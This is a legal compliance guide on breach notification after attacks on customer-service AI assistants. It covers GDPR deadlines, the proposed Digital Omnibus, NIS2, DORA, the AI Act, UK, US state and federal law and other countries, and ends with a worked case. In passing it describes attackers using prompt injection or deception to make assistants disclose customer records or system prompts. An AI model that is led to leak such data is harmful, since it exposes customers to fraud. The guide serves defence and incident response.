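| A supplier reports a breach of the company's data | How many people it affects | When the message arrives |

In one of the EDPB's examples, someone shows a company evidence that they have received another customer's data by mistake. The company is then aware of the breach beyond doubt. A screenshot from a chatbot is slightly weaker evidence because models can make up text, which justifies a quick check against the database but not a delay to reconstruct the full session. One confirmed record is enough to start the notification period, even if finding the rest takes another month.

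A company can't gain time by leaving alerts unread. The EDPB warns that if a company fails to act promptly and a breach did occur, the supervisory authority could treat this as a failure to notify. Under the GDPR, companies are also expected to be able to detect breaches. A company that overlooks an attack for 44 days might still report it on time, because the deadline runs from discovery, and then face a penalty for poor security under Article 32. The EDPB treats failure to notify and poor security as separate infringements. Failure to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

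The notification period includes nights and weekends. Under the EU's 1971 regulation on time limits, which the EDPB cites, the period excludes the hour in which the event occurs, so a company that becomes aware of a breach at 18:20 on a Friday has until 19:00 on Monday. The regulation also requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days, which might extend this deadline, but relying on that would be unwise.

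### Assessing the risk

A company has to report a breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It has to tell the people affected only if the risk is likely to be high.

| Risk to the people affected | Report to the authority | Tell the people | Record internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | No | No | Yes |
| Likely, but not high | Yes | No | Yes |
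| Likely to be high | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company has to judge how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The EDPB's list of harms includes fraud, identity theft, discrimination, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's data. Harm is usually more likely after an attack on an assistant than after an accidental leak, because the attacker made an effort to get the records.

Order data can be dangerous even when it looks harmless. With a name, an email address and a recent purchase, a thief can write a convincing message about a failed delivery. The same fields from an online pharmacy may reveal an illness, and a delivery address can put someone hiding from a violent partner in physical danger. By contrast, if a customer accidentally sees the status of one stranger's parcel and reports it, the disclosure has probably created no risk worth reporting.

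Encryption rarely excuses a company from notifying after a prompt injection breach. The model needs readable text to write its answer, so whatever the attacker received in the chat was readable too. Encryption often does excuse a company after the loss of a laptop or a backup, because a thief without the key can't read the data.

The assessment can change later. A company that first decided against telling its customers has to reconsider if email addresses taken in the attack turn up in a phishing campaign.

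### What the report contains

Article 33(3) requires at least four things:

1. A description of the breach, including where possible the types and approximate numbers of people and records.
2. The name and contact details of the data protection officer or another contact.
3. The likely consequences.
4. The measures that the company has taken or proposes, including any that reduce the harm.

For a chatbot attack, the description should state what the assistant could access and which fields it disclosed. The numbers can be given as a range, for example from the number of people whose data appeared in replies to the total if the other fetched records also leaked. The EDPB makes clear that the lack of an exact number should not delay the report.

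Article 33(4) allows the company to supply the information in phases. The first report should state what is still missing, and the authority should then agree with the company how and when to provide it. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. The EDPB gives the example of a lost USB key that is later found in the office. A team that is fairly sure on the third day that there was a breach should therefore report it. If the team misses the 72-hour deadline, it must explain why.

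A campaign may consist of hundreds of small breaches, one per session. The EDPB accepts a single "bundled" report if the breaches involve the same type of data, taken in the same way over a fairly short time. Breaches by fifty accounts that exploited the same faulty order lookup would qualify. If some attackers instead obtained payment details through the email assistant, the company should report those breaches separately.

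A company with establishments in several EU countries normally reports a breach to one lead authority, usually the one in the country of its main establishment, and lists the other countries where it has affected customers. If it is unsure which authority leads, it should at least notify the one where the breach took place. A company with no establishment in the EU must report to the authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them.

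### Telling customers and keeping the register

Article 34 requires the company to tell people at high risk "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in hours. The EDPB interprets this to mean as soon as possible. If there is an immediate threat of identity theft, the company may have to tell customers before it notifies the authority.

The notice has to describe the breach in plain language and give a contact, the likely consequences and the company's measures in response. Its main purpose is to help people protect themselves, so it should tell them what to watch for. "Someone may contact you about a recent order and ask for a card number" is more useful than an assurance that the company takes privacy seriously.

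Under Article 34(3), the company need not write to people if encryption or a similar measure made the data unreadable, if later steps mean that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise, or if writing to each person would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must make a public announcement or do something equally effective. Cancelling a password reset link before anyone has used it may satisfy the second condition. Switching off the order lookup does not, because the attacker still has the records.

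Article 33(5) requires the company to keep an internal record of every breach, including those it decides not to report. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedial action in enough detail for the authority to check compliance. The company should also record the reasons for its risk assessment and when it considered itself aware of the breach, since an authority is likely to ask about both.

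### Who has to tell whom

When a retailer buys a chatbot from a vendor that built it on another company's model, the retailer is the controller because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. The vendor is a processor because it handles that data on the retailer's behalf. The model company is usually a further processor working for the vendor, often called a sub-processor.

| Company | Usual role | Whom it must tell | What it has to establish first |
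|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Sub-processor | The vendor | That a breach occurred |
| Chatbot vendor | Processor | Every retailer affected | That a breach occurred |
| Retailer | Controller | The authority, and customers at high risk | How serious the risk is |

The model company and the vendor should pass on what they know at once and send details later. They should not wait to assess the risk, because that is the retailer's job. The vendor may file the report for the retailer if the contract allows it, but the retailer remains legally responsible. These roles depend on what each company actually does. If the vendor uses the chats to train its own products, it becomes a controller for that purpose and has its own duty to report a breach of that data.

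A processor must also notify "without undue delay", but the GDPR sets no limit in hours. The EDPB considers that the retailer, in principle, becomes aware once the processor has informed it. If the contracts allow 48 hours at each step, a breach at the model company can take four days to reach the retailer, and a regulator could receive the report a week after someone discovered the breach. Retailers should ask for a limit of 24 hours or less and ask the vendor to impose the same limit on its own suppliers.

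A company may still be at fault for reporting a breach late even if its supplier was slow to tell it. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a fault that had made some users' private posts public. Twitter's Irish company was the controller and its American parent was the processor. The parent had recognised the problem as a likely breach by January 3, 2019, but the Irish company learned of it only on January 7 and reported it the next day. The Commission held that the Irish company should have known by January 3, because the group had failed to follow its own procedure. A retailer and an independent vendor are less closely connected than two companies in the same group, but a regulator could make a similar argument against a retailer that never set up a working channel for its vendor's breach warnings.

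The retailer will often be the only one able to recognise an attack on its assistant. The model company sees a request for order details and the answer, but can't tell whether the person in the chat owns that order. The notification chain matters more when the supplier is the victim, as in the thefts from inference providers that Dragos exposed, because the retailer's logs would contain no trace of the attack.

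### The Digital Omnibus

These rules may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws that the European Commission proposed on November 19, 2025. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They would file through a single EU portal also used for reports under other incident laws. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* adds that there would be a common form and a list of situations likely to pose a high risk.

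None of this is law as of December 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on October 21. Talks can start only when the European Parliament has a position too. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Parliament expects to settle on one in February 2027. The EU's heads of government had asked for agreement by the end of 2026.

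In the Council of the EU, member states' governments rejected the EU portal for incident reports. Each country would instead have its own entry point, alongside an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Several governments had argued that a central portal would complicate incident response and could endanger national security, according to a June note from the Council to member states' ambassadors (2026).

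A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) followed the Commission in limiting reports to high-risk breaches. It kept the duties to assess and document each breach. It also asked the EDPB for two lists, one of circumstances likely to create a high risk and one of circumstances that are not. A company would still have to report a high-risk breach if the EDPB had not yet published the lists.

The October text probably keeps the threshold, since the note to ambassadors recorded broad agreement on most of the GDPR changes, but it is less certain to keep the 96-hour deadline. Neither The Brussels Times nor White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* gives the Council's position on either point, so companies should check Article 33 in the mandate (document ST 14756/2026) before basing plans on either.

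In the European Parliament, the committees on civil liberties and on industry share responsibility for the Digital Omnibus. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says their joint draft report from June 2026 largely preserves GDPR safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reported that an earlier draft would have rolled back measures meant to ease compliance. That suggests a harder negotiation over the GDPR as a whole, but it doesn't show what Parliament will want on breach reports.

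The breach provisions may be among the less disputed parts of the package. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, support the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Both bodies oppose other parts, including the new definition of personal data.

A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make almost no difference for most companies, because the first report will be a rough outline anyway and the details will follow. The higher reporting threshold would matter more, because a leak of names and parcel statuses, which a company may have to report today, would often need only an entry in the register.

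The proposal would also remove a check on the company's judgement. At present, a company that wrongly rates a breach as moderate still has to report it, and the authority can then order it to tell its customers. Under the proposal, a company that made the same mistake would tell neither the authority nor its customers.

### NIS2, DORA and the AI Act

Some companies have to report the same attack under other laws as well, often sooner and to a different authority.

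| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors | Within 24 hours of awareness | A fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness, and a final report a month after that |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | An update within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report within a month of the update |
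| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Within 15 days of awareness, or sooner for the gravest incidents | A complete report if the first was incomplete |

**NIS2** is the EU's cybersecurity directive, which each member state applies through its own law. It covers online marketplaces, cloud services, postal companies and many others, but usually not a shop that sells only its own goods online. The duty to notify applies only to significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

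For marketplaces and some other digital services, a 2024 implementing regulation sets more precise criteria for reportable incidents. These include direct losses above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover (whichever is lower), a malicious compromise of the service's data, and the theft of trade secrets. If a marketplace treats its system prompt as a trade secret, extracting the prompt could therefore be reportable under NIS2 even though it involves no personal data. No public case shows whether an authority would take that view, but a marketplace that claims trade secret protection for its prompt should at least record why it did or didn't report.

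**DORA**, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. It replaces NIS2's reporting duties for financial firms but not those of the GDPR. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss, or exceeds two of several thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients. A successful attack on a bank's assistant could meet the unauthorised-access test with very few victims. If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must also tell them without undue delay.

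**Article 73 of the AI Act** requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It does not cover an ordinary support assistant, because answering questions about orders is not among the high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, listed in Annex III. An assistant that also decides whether a customer qualifies for a loan could be high-risk. A data theft from such a system might count as a serious incident, because the definition includes violations of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. A company that uses the system must inform the provider of the incident.

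The AI part of the Digital Omnibus is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Rijo reports that it moved the obligations for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The better reading is that Article 73 has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply on those later dates. A lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

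Suppliers may have their own reporting duties. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of software products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. That requirement could apply to a vendor that sells its chatbot as an installable product.

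### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Articles 33 and 34 almost word for word when it left the EU. A company must report a breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell people who are at high risk and record every breach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the ICO with the Information Commission but leaves these rules in place. The EDPB's guidelines are no longer binding in the UK, although the ICO still considers them helpful.

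The largest practical difference is that a report in one jurisdiction doesn't count in the other. A British retailer with no establishment in the EU that sells to customers in France, Italy and Spain would need to notify four authorities about one attack. The maximum fine for failing to notify the ICO is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If the Digital Omnibus passes, a moderate-risk breach would have to be reported in the UK but not in the EU. The deadline for reporting a high-risk breach would be 72 hours in the UK and possibly 96 hours in the EU. A company with customers in both would do best to keep a single procedure based on the UK's stricter rules.

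The ICO also punishes slow responses. In October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. An automated alert came within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against its own target of one hour. The attack did not involve chatbots, and the fine was for inadequate security rather than late notification, but the same reasoning would apply to an unread alert about an assistant.

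NIS2, DORA and the AI Act are not part of UK law. The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require larger online marketplaces and cloud services to report an incident within 72 hours if its impact is substantial. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, provides for a first notice within 24 hours and extends the regime to managed service providers. Companies in these sectors should check which provisions are in force. Banks and insurers must also report serious incidents to the Financial Conduct Authority under its general rule, which requires firms to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know.

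## Notification duties in the United States and other countries

All 50 states and the District of Columbia have their own data breach notification laws, and federal rules add duties for health care, finance and public companies, but no federal law requires every company to report a breach. Each state's law generally protects its residents wherever the company is based, so a retailer with customers across the country may have to check dozens of laws after one attack on its assistant.

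### The data that state laws cover

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person and makes notification depend on the risk. Most state laws start from a list of data types instead. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), California's law covers a person's name together with any of the following:

- a social security number or other government identity number;
- an account or card number, with any code needed to use it;
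- medical or health insurance information;
- biometric or genetic data;
- data from a licence plate reader.

California's law also covers a username or email address leaked with a password or security answer that would open an online account, even if no name leaked. It does not cover a name leaked with a delivery address and a list of past orders, so it would not normally require a report of such a leak, though a European regulator would probably expect one.

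The lists differ from state to state, as these examples show. The Texas entries follow the definition of sensitive personal information in section 521.002 of the state's Business and Commerce Code.

| Leaked data | California | New York | Texas | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and past orders | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Name and social security number | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
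| Email address and working password | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Listed with a name, or if enough for identity fraud |
| Name and a doctor's diagnosis | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

Orders from an online pharmacy are harder to classify. A prescription usually reveals a medical condition, so it probably counts as medical information in the first three states, but an order for cold remedies reveals much less.

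A company should combine everything the attacker learned about each person before comparing it with the lists. An attacker may use one account to obtain a customer's name and another to obtain the same customer's bank details. Neither session appears to require a notice under state law on its own, but the two together may. The company should also check free text, because customers sometimes type a Social Security number into a support ticket that the assistant can later retrieve.

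### Access and acquisition

California, Texas and many other states require notice only when an unauthorised person has acquired the data, or when the company reasonably believes one has. New York's law also applies when someone has accessed the data without acquiring it (New York State Senate, *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information*, 2025). The laws of Florida, Connecticut and New Jersey also cover access.

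New York lists signs that someone viewed, used or altered the data as evidence of access, and signs that someone downloaded or copied it, or opened a fraudulent account with it, as evidence of acquisition.

The distinction rarely matters when data is stolen through a chat window, because the reply puts a copy on the attacker's screen and the company would struggle to argue that the attacker had not acquired it. It matters more when an attacker takes over an account, because the company may be able to prove a login but not copying. The login could be enough to require notification in New York, but in Texas the company would need to look for more evidence.

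The duty to notify is less certain for records that the assistant fetched but never displayed. Complete logs can support an argument that the attacker neither accessed nor acquired the data, but without them the company may be unable to rule out a reasonable belief that the attacker received it.

A company might also argue that it authorised the disclosure, since its own assistant gave the data to a logged-in customer. Maine's law largely excludes this argument, because the Maine Legislature's *Notice of Risk to Personal Data* counts someone who gains access by fraud, misrepresentation or "subterfuge" as an "unauthorized person". A customer who lies to an assistant to get a stranger's records fits that description well. Most states' laws have no such explicit wording, but permission to use an assistant does not include permission to read other people's records.

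Washington State may add a rule specifically about AI. In November 2026 its attorney general recommended that companies using AI tell residents if an AI agent gains unauthorised access to their personal information, according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*. The recommendation is not law, and it may not cover the usual attack on a customer assistant, in which the agent has permission to read the records but the person in the chat does not.

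### Exemptions for a low risk of harm

Some states excuse a company from notifying if harm is unlikely. In Maine, most companies must investigate the likelihood of misuse, and must notify residents only if misuse has happened or is reasonably possible, according to the Maine Legislature's *Security breach notice requirements*. Information brokers, which sell data about people, don't get this exemption. Other companies will seldom qualify for the exemption after a deliberate attack, because someone who worked to get the data probably wants to use it.

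New York's exemption is narrower. It covers an inadvertent disclosure by people authorised to see the data, only if the company reasonably decides that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. An employee who emails a file to the wrong colleague might qualify, but an attack through an assistant almost certainly does not, because the attacker had no authority to see the data. A company that relies on the exemption must keep its written reasons for five years and, if more than 500 residents are affected, send them to the attorney general within ten days.

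California's notification law has no general exemption for low-risk breaches. Texas's law has none either, according to *Texas*, a summary by the law firm DWT. In both states, a company must give notice of a leaked Social Security number even if it is confident that nobody will misuse it. State laws can therefore be stricter than the GDPR for the types of data they list and much weaker for all other data.

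### Deadlines and filings in four states

| State | Deadline for telling residents | Reason for taking longer | Report to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days after discovery or notification | Police request, or time needed to establish scope and restore the system | Sample notice to the attorney general within 15 days of telling residents, if more than 500 |
| New York | 30 days after discovery | Police request only | Attorney general, Department of State and State Police, for any number of residents |
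| Texas | 60 days after determining that a breach occurred | Police request, or time needed to establish scope and restore the system | Attorney general within 30 days of that determination, if at least 250 residents |
| Maine | 30 days after becoming aware and identifying the scope | Police request | Attorney general or the company's state regulator, for any number of residents |

Deadlines can differ considerably even where states allow the same number of days. If a retailer discovers a breach on June 1 and needs until June 20 to identify the victims, its deadline would be July 1 in New York and July 20 in Maine. Both states also require notice without unreasonable delay, so the retailer may have to notify victims before those dates.

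New York used to allow companies extra time to determine the scope of a breach and repair their systems, as California still does. A law signed in December 2024 removed that allowance, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *New York Enacts Immediate Updates to Breach Notification Law* (2025). A company with customers in both states should plan around New York's rule. If its list of affected people is still incomplete on day 30, it should notify those it has identified and write to others as it finds them.

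In Texas, the report to the attorney general is due earlier than the notice to residents. The report must describe the breach and the company's response, and state how many residents have already received a notice. The attorney general then publishes the filing in an online list, where journalists may learn of the breach before the customers do, so it is safer to write to customers first.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) surveyed the laws in force on January 1, 2026. The group counted 20 states that give companies a fixed number of days, from 30 to 60, to tell residents. Its list omits Maine, perhaps because Maine's period doesn't start until the company knows the scope of the breach. The other laws use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". The survey also found that 36 states require a report to the attorney general or another state agency.

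The group supported California's 30-day rule, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It found that only about 10% of the 2020 to 2025 California notices with both a breach date and a notification date would have met such a deadline. That figure probably understates compliance, because the legal period starts when the breach is discovered, not when it occurs. Meta's notice about the Instagram attack was dated 56 days after the breach began but only 12 days after Meta discovered it.

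**When a vendor holds the data.** All four states require a company that holds data for someone else to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. New York also sets a limit of 30 days. In California, the owner's 30-day notification deadline runs from when it receives the vendor's warning, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). New York's deadline runs from when "the breach has been discovered", but the law doesn't specify by whom. A cautious retailer would therefore count from the day its chatbot vendor discovered the breach, which is another reason to require the vendor to report breaches within a day.

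California requires a breach notice to be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and to use five headings, from "What Happened?" to "For More Information". Meta's notice, as filed in California, uses nearly the same headings but is titled "Notice of security incident". A notice that California requires should use the statutory title. Meta said the attackers may have seen information including contact details, dates of birth, direct messages and account activity, and may also have entered connected Facebook and Threads accounts. Most of those items are not on California's list of information that triggers the duty to notify, but the attackers could set a working password, which may be enough to bring the incident within the law.

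California requires any identity theft protection the company offers to be free for at least 12 months if Social Security or other government identity numbers leaked from the company's own systems. Notices about stolen accounts also need to go to an address the attacker doesn't control, since the attacker may have changed the email address on the account.

State penalties for failing to notify are modest compared with those under the GDPR. New York fines up to $20 per missed notice, normally capped at $250,000, though the attorney general can also recover residents' losses. Maine fines up to $2,500 a day. Lawsuits may cost more, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 24 states that expressly allow individuals to sue over notification failures.

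### Federal rules and New York's financial rule

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Health care providers, insurers and their vendors | Unpermitted access to or disclosure of health information | Up to 60 days after discovery |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Lenders and other financial businesses outside banking | Acquisition of unencrypted data about at least 500 consumers | Up to 30 days after discovery |
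| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Public companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after finding it material |
| CIRCIA | Covered companies in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred, once a final rule is in effect |
| New York's 23 NYCRR Part 500 | Financial firms licensed by the state | An incident that must also be reported to another authority, or that seriously threatens operations | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |

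**HIPAA**, the federal health privacy law, covers health plans, most health care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It protects more than diagnoses, so a clinic's assistant can cause a breach by telling a stranger when another patient has an appointment.

The law presumes a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised. The organisation must consider four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data was, who received it, whether that person acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. The second factor is hard to satisfy when the recipient is a stranger who set out to extract the data.

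The organisation must tell patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects at least 500 people, it must tell the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time. It can report smaller breaches to HHS after the end of the calendar year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the organisation must also inform the media there.

HIPAA treats a breach as discovered once the organisation knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so an unread alert can start the notification period. In New York, an organisation that reports a breach to HHS must also inform the state attorney general within five business days, even when the data is not on New York's own list.

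**The FTC Safeguards Rule** covers businesses such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. It also covers retailers that issue their own credit cards, but not those that only accept other companies' cards. A covered business reports a breach to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, and state law determines whether it must also tell customers.

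The rule treats unauthorised access to unencrypted customer information as acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence that nothing was acquired. Good logs of the assistant's tool calls and replies could provide that evidence for records it fetched but did not display. The rule covers nearly all non-public information about a financial customer, so a company may have to report a breach to the FTC even if the data is not on any state's list.

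Public companies use **Form 8-K** to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form requires them to describe a material cybersecurity incident, including its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. A company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The US attorney general can allow the company to delay disclosure if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

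An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an incident to include a series of related events, so a company can't dismiss a campaign as immaterial by assessing each session separately. Five banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, so companies should check the current form before relying on these details.

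A stolen system prompt can be an incident under the SEC's definition, which covers any information on the company's systems. For most retailers, losing a prompt about refunds and tone of voice would make no difference to investors. It could be material in three situations:

- The company's main product depends on the prompt, and a competitor could use it to take a significant share of sales.
- The prompt contains credentials or reveals a flaw that exposes an important system.
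- The leak is likely to cost the company a major customer or lead to serious litigation.

A company that tells a court its prompt is among its most valuable assets, as OpenEvidence did, will find it harder to tell investors that the theft of that prompt was immaterial. OpenEvidence is privately held, so this rule did not apply to it.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (**CIRCIA**) will require companies to report substantial incidents to the US cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty takes effect only through a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care should check the Federal Register for a final rule and its effective date.

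Under the 2024 proposal, reportable incidents would include a substantial loss of confidentiality and unauthorised access through a compromised cloud or other outside provider. The theft of a few customers' order histories would probably be too small to qualify, but a theft at a model supplier that exposed a hospital group's conversations might.

**New York's financial rule**, 23 NYCRR Part 500, covers banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. One trigger for its 72-hour deadline to notify the department is an incident that the firm must also report to another government body. New York's general breach law requires a report to the attorney general even if only one resident is affected, so one leaked bank login could trigger the deadline. The rule also covers incidents at the firm's suppliers, and the firm must update the department as it learns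 more.

Banks have an even shorter federal deadline of 36 hours to tell their main regulator, but only for incidents that seriously disrupt their business or are likely to. This would usually exclude a data theft that leaves the bank running normally. Following one of these rules may also satisfy part of state law. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 42 states exempt financial institutions that comply with the federal law on financial privacy, and 33 exempt organisations that comply with HIPAA. New York still requires a company that has notified customers under a federal rule to make the filings with state agencies.

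### Australia, Canada, India and China

Like the EU, Australia and Canada cover personal information generally, but both require notification only above a certain level of harm. India and China set much shorter deadlines for notification of some incidents.

| Country | Trigger | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Serious harm is likely | Up to 30 days to assess a suspicion, then as soon as practicable |
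| Canada | A real risk of significant harm | As soon as feasible |
| India | Serious cyber incidents, including data breaches | Six hours after noticing |
| China | An actual or possible leak of personal information | Immediately, and within four hours for large incidents |

Under **Australia's** Privacy Act 1988, a company that suspects a serious breach must take all reasonable steps to assess it within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe that serious harm is likely, it must tell the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. It does not have to notify them if it acts quickly enough that serious harm is no longer likely. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt.

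**Canada's** federal privacy law, PIPEDA, includes humiliation and damage to reputation or relationships in its definition of significant harm. A leaked order history could therefore require a notice if the purchases were embarrassing, even though a thief couldn't use it to open an account. The company considers how sensitive the information is and how likely someone is to misuse it. It must also keep a record of every breach for two years, including those it doesn't report.

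**India's** six-hour rule comes from the April 2022 directions of CERT-In, the government's cyber response agency. The incidents that must be reported include attacks on AI applications and data leaks. CERT-In's later guidance limits the six-hour deadline to more serious incidents, including data breaches, so a failed attempt to extract a prompt probably isn't covered. The directions also require companies to keep system logs for 180 days.

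A separate Indian law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, will require companies to inform the data-protection board and every affected person of a breach, whatever the level of risk. Companies will have to send the board a detailed report within 72 hours. Rules published in November 2025 give them 18 months to prepare, until May 2027, unless the government shortens the transition.

**China's** Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to act and notify immediately when a leak has or may have occurred. The company may not have to tell individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm. Since November 1, 2025, separate rules have given most network operators four hours to report larger incidents, such as a leak affecting more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The theft of a few thousand order records would normally fall below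 that threshold, but the duty under the privacy law would still apply.

Companies with customers in India or China can't finish scoping a breach within the four- or six-hour reporting deadlines. They need a short report template prepared in advance, with fields for the time of discovery, the affected system and the facts still missing.

### Duties under contracts

A company may have to warn its business customers before it has to report to any regulator. Contracts for software and data services commonly require notice within 24, 48 or 72 hours, and some count from the first suspicion of a breach. If a retailer's chatbot vendor receives a credible alert at 10 a.m. on Monday and its contract allows 24 hours from suspicion, it has to warn the retailer by 10 a.m. on Tuesday, even if it is still checking whether the assistant invented the apparently leaked record.

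The contract may also cover data that no privacy law protects. If a vendor wrote an assistant's system prompt from a bank's internal rules, the prompt may contain the bank's confidential information. The vendor could then have to notify the bank if an attacker extracted the prompt, even though the attack exposed no personal data.

Other contracts matter as well:

- Card-network rules require a merchant to tell its payment bank promptly about a suspected theft of card data.
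- Cyber-insurance policies often require early notice and the insurer's consent before the company hires lawyers or investigators.
- Agreements with partners, such as delivery firms, may require a warning if the assistant can reach their systems.

The company should keep a list of these contracts with each one's trigger, deadline and emergency contact, because lawyers can't read 300 agreements on the night of an attack. The list should also show which customers share an assistant or database, so that if the company finds a flaw through one retailer, it knows which others to check.

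A vendor that serves several retailers must keep each retailer's data separate when it notifies them of a breach, or it may disclose one retailer's records to another.

### Notifying when no law requires it

Suppose an attacker obtains the names, email addresses and recent orders of 2,000 of a retailer's customers in Ohio and Texas. Neither state's list of data that triggers notification includes those fields, and no contract or sector rule requires the retailer to notify the customers, so it has to decide for itself whether to tell them.

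The main reason to warn customers is that those who know about the theft are more likely to distrust a call about a failed delivery. The retailer's staff can also use the warning to recognise callers who have stolen enough information to impersonate a customer.

The retailer may also be unable to keep the attack secret. If the same attack affected people in France, the retailer may have to notify them, and an American customer could read about it the next day. That may damage the customer's trust more than hearing from the retailer directly.

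Federal consumer-protection law can also in effect require disclosure when silence makes harm more likely, according to a May 2022 blog post by FTC staff. The post is not a regulation, and the argument is strongest when customers could prevent a particular harm if they knew about the breach. Still, checking the state lists does not settle every legal question.

The arguments against notifying also have some merit. People who receive many notices may start to ignore them, including the ones about bank details. A vague notice can frighten customers without giving them anything to do. Criminals can imitate it in phishing emails, and it may lead to lawsuits. If the company announces a flaw before it has contained the attack, more people may try to exploit it.

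Most of these objections apply to poorly timed or useless notices. A short, specific message after containment avoids much of the harm, and an email costs little. The retailer in the example should tell its customers, because the stolen details are enough for a convincing fraud and customers can take precautions. If the attacker had seen only that an unnamed parcel had arrived, a message would probably worry people more than it helped them.

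A leaked prompt with no personal data rarely justifies a message to all customers. The company should inform anyone who needs to act, such as the bank whose rules the prompt contained or the supplier whose key was in it. It should also record why it didn't tell others, since it would have to reconsider that decision if it later found that the attacker had also reached customer records.

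## A worked case with deadlines and notices

Suppose the invented retailer whose logs showed 3,450 affected people is based in Ireland. Of those affected, 2,000 live in the EU, 350 in the UK and 1,100 in the US, including 600 in California. The attacker saw their names, email addresses, recent orders, and the security questions and answers used to recover locked accounts. The security answer is the most dangerous item because anyone who has it and the email address can get into the account. Its exposure makes a high risk to customers likely under European law, and California's breach notification law covers that combination of data.

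On Tuesday, October 6, 2026, at 14:00, an analyst matches an order shown in the chat to a real customer. The match confirms the breach, but the team will need until October 19 to finish the full count.

### The calendar

| Date | What is due | What the retailer knows | What follows later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, October 9, 14:00 | Reports to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the UK's ICO | Which tool failed, which types of data it returned, and that it exposed between 1,200 and 4,600 people | The count for each country, the date of the first theft, and whether anyone used the security answers |
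| Saturday, October 10, 14:00 | Nothing today, but the EU report under the proposed 96-hour rule | Much the same as on Friday | The same details |
| As soon as possible | Notices to customers in the EU and the UK | The first 1,200 names | Notices to the others as the team identifies them |
| Thursday, November 5 | Last day for notices to the 600 Californians | All 3,450 names | Notices to anyone the team finds afterwards |
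| Friday, November 20 | Last day for the sample notice to California's attorney general, if the Californians' notices went out on November 5 | The same list | Corrections, if the facts change |

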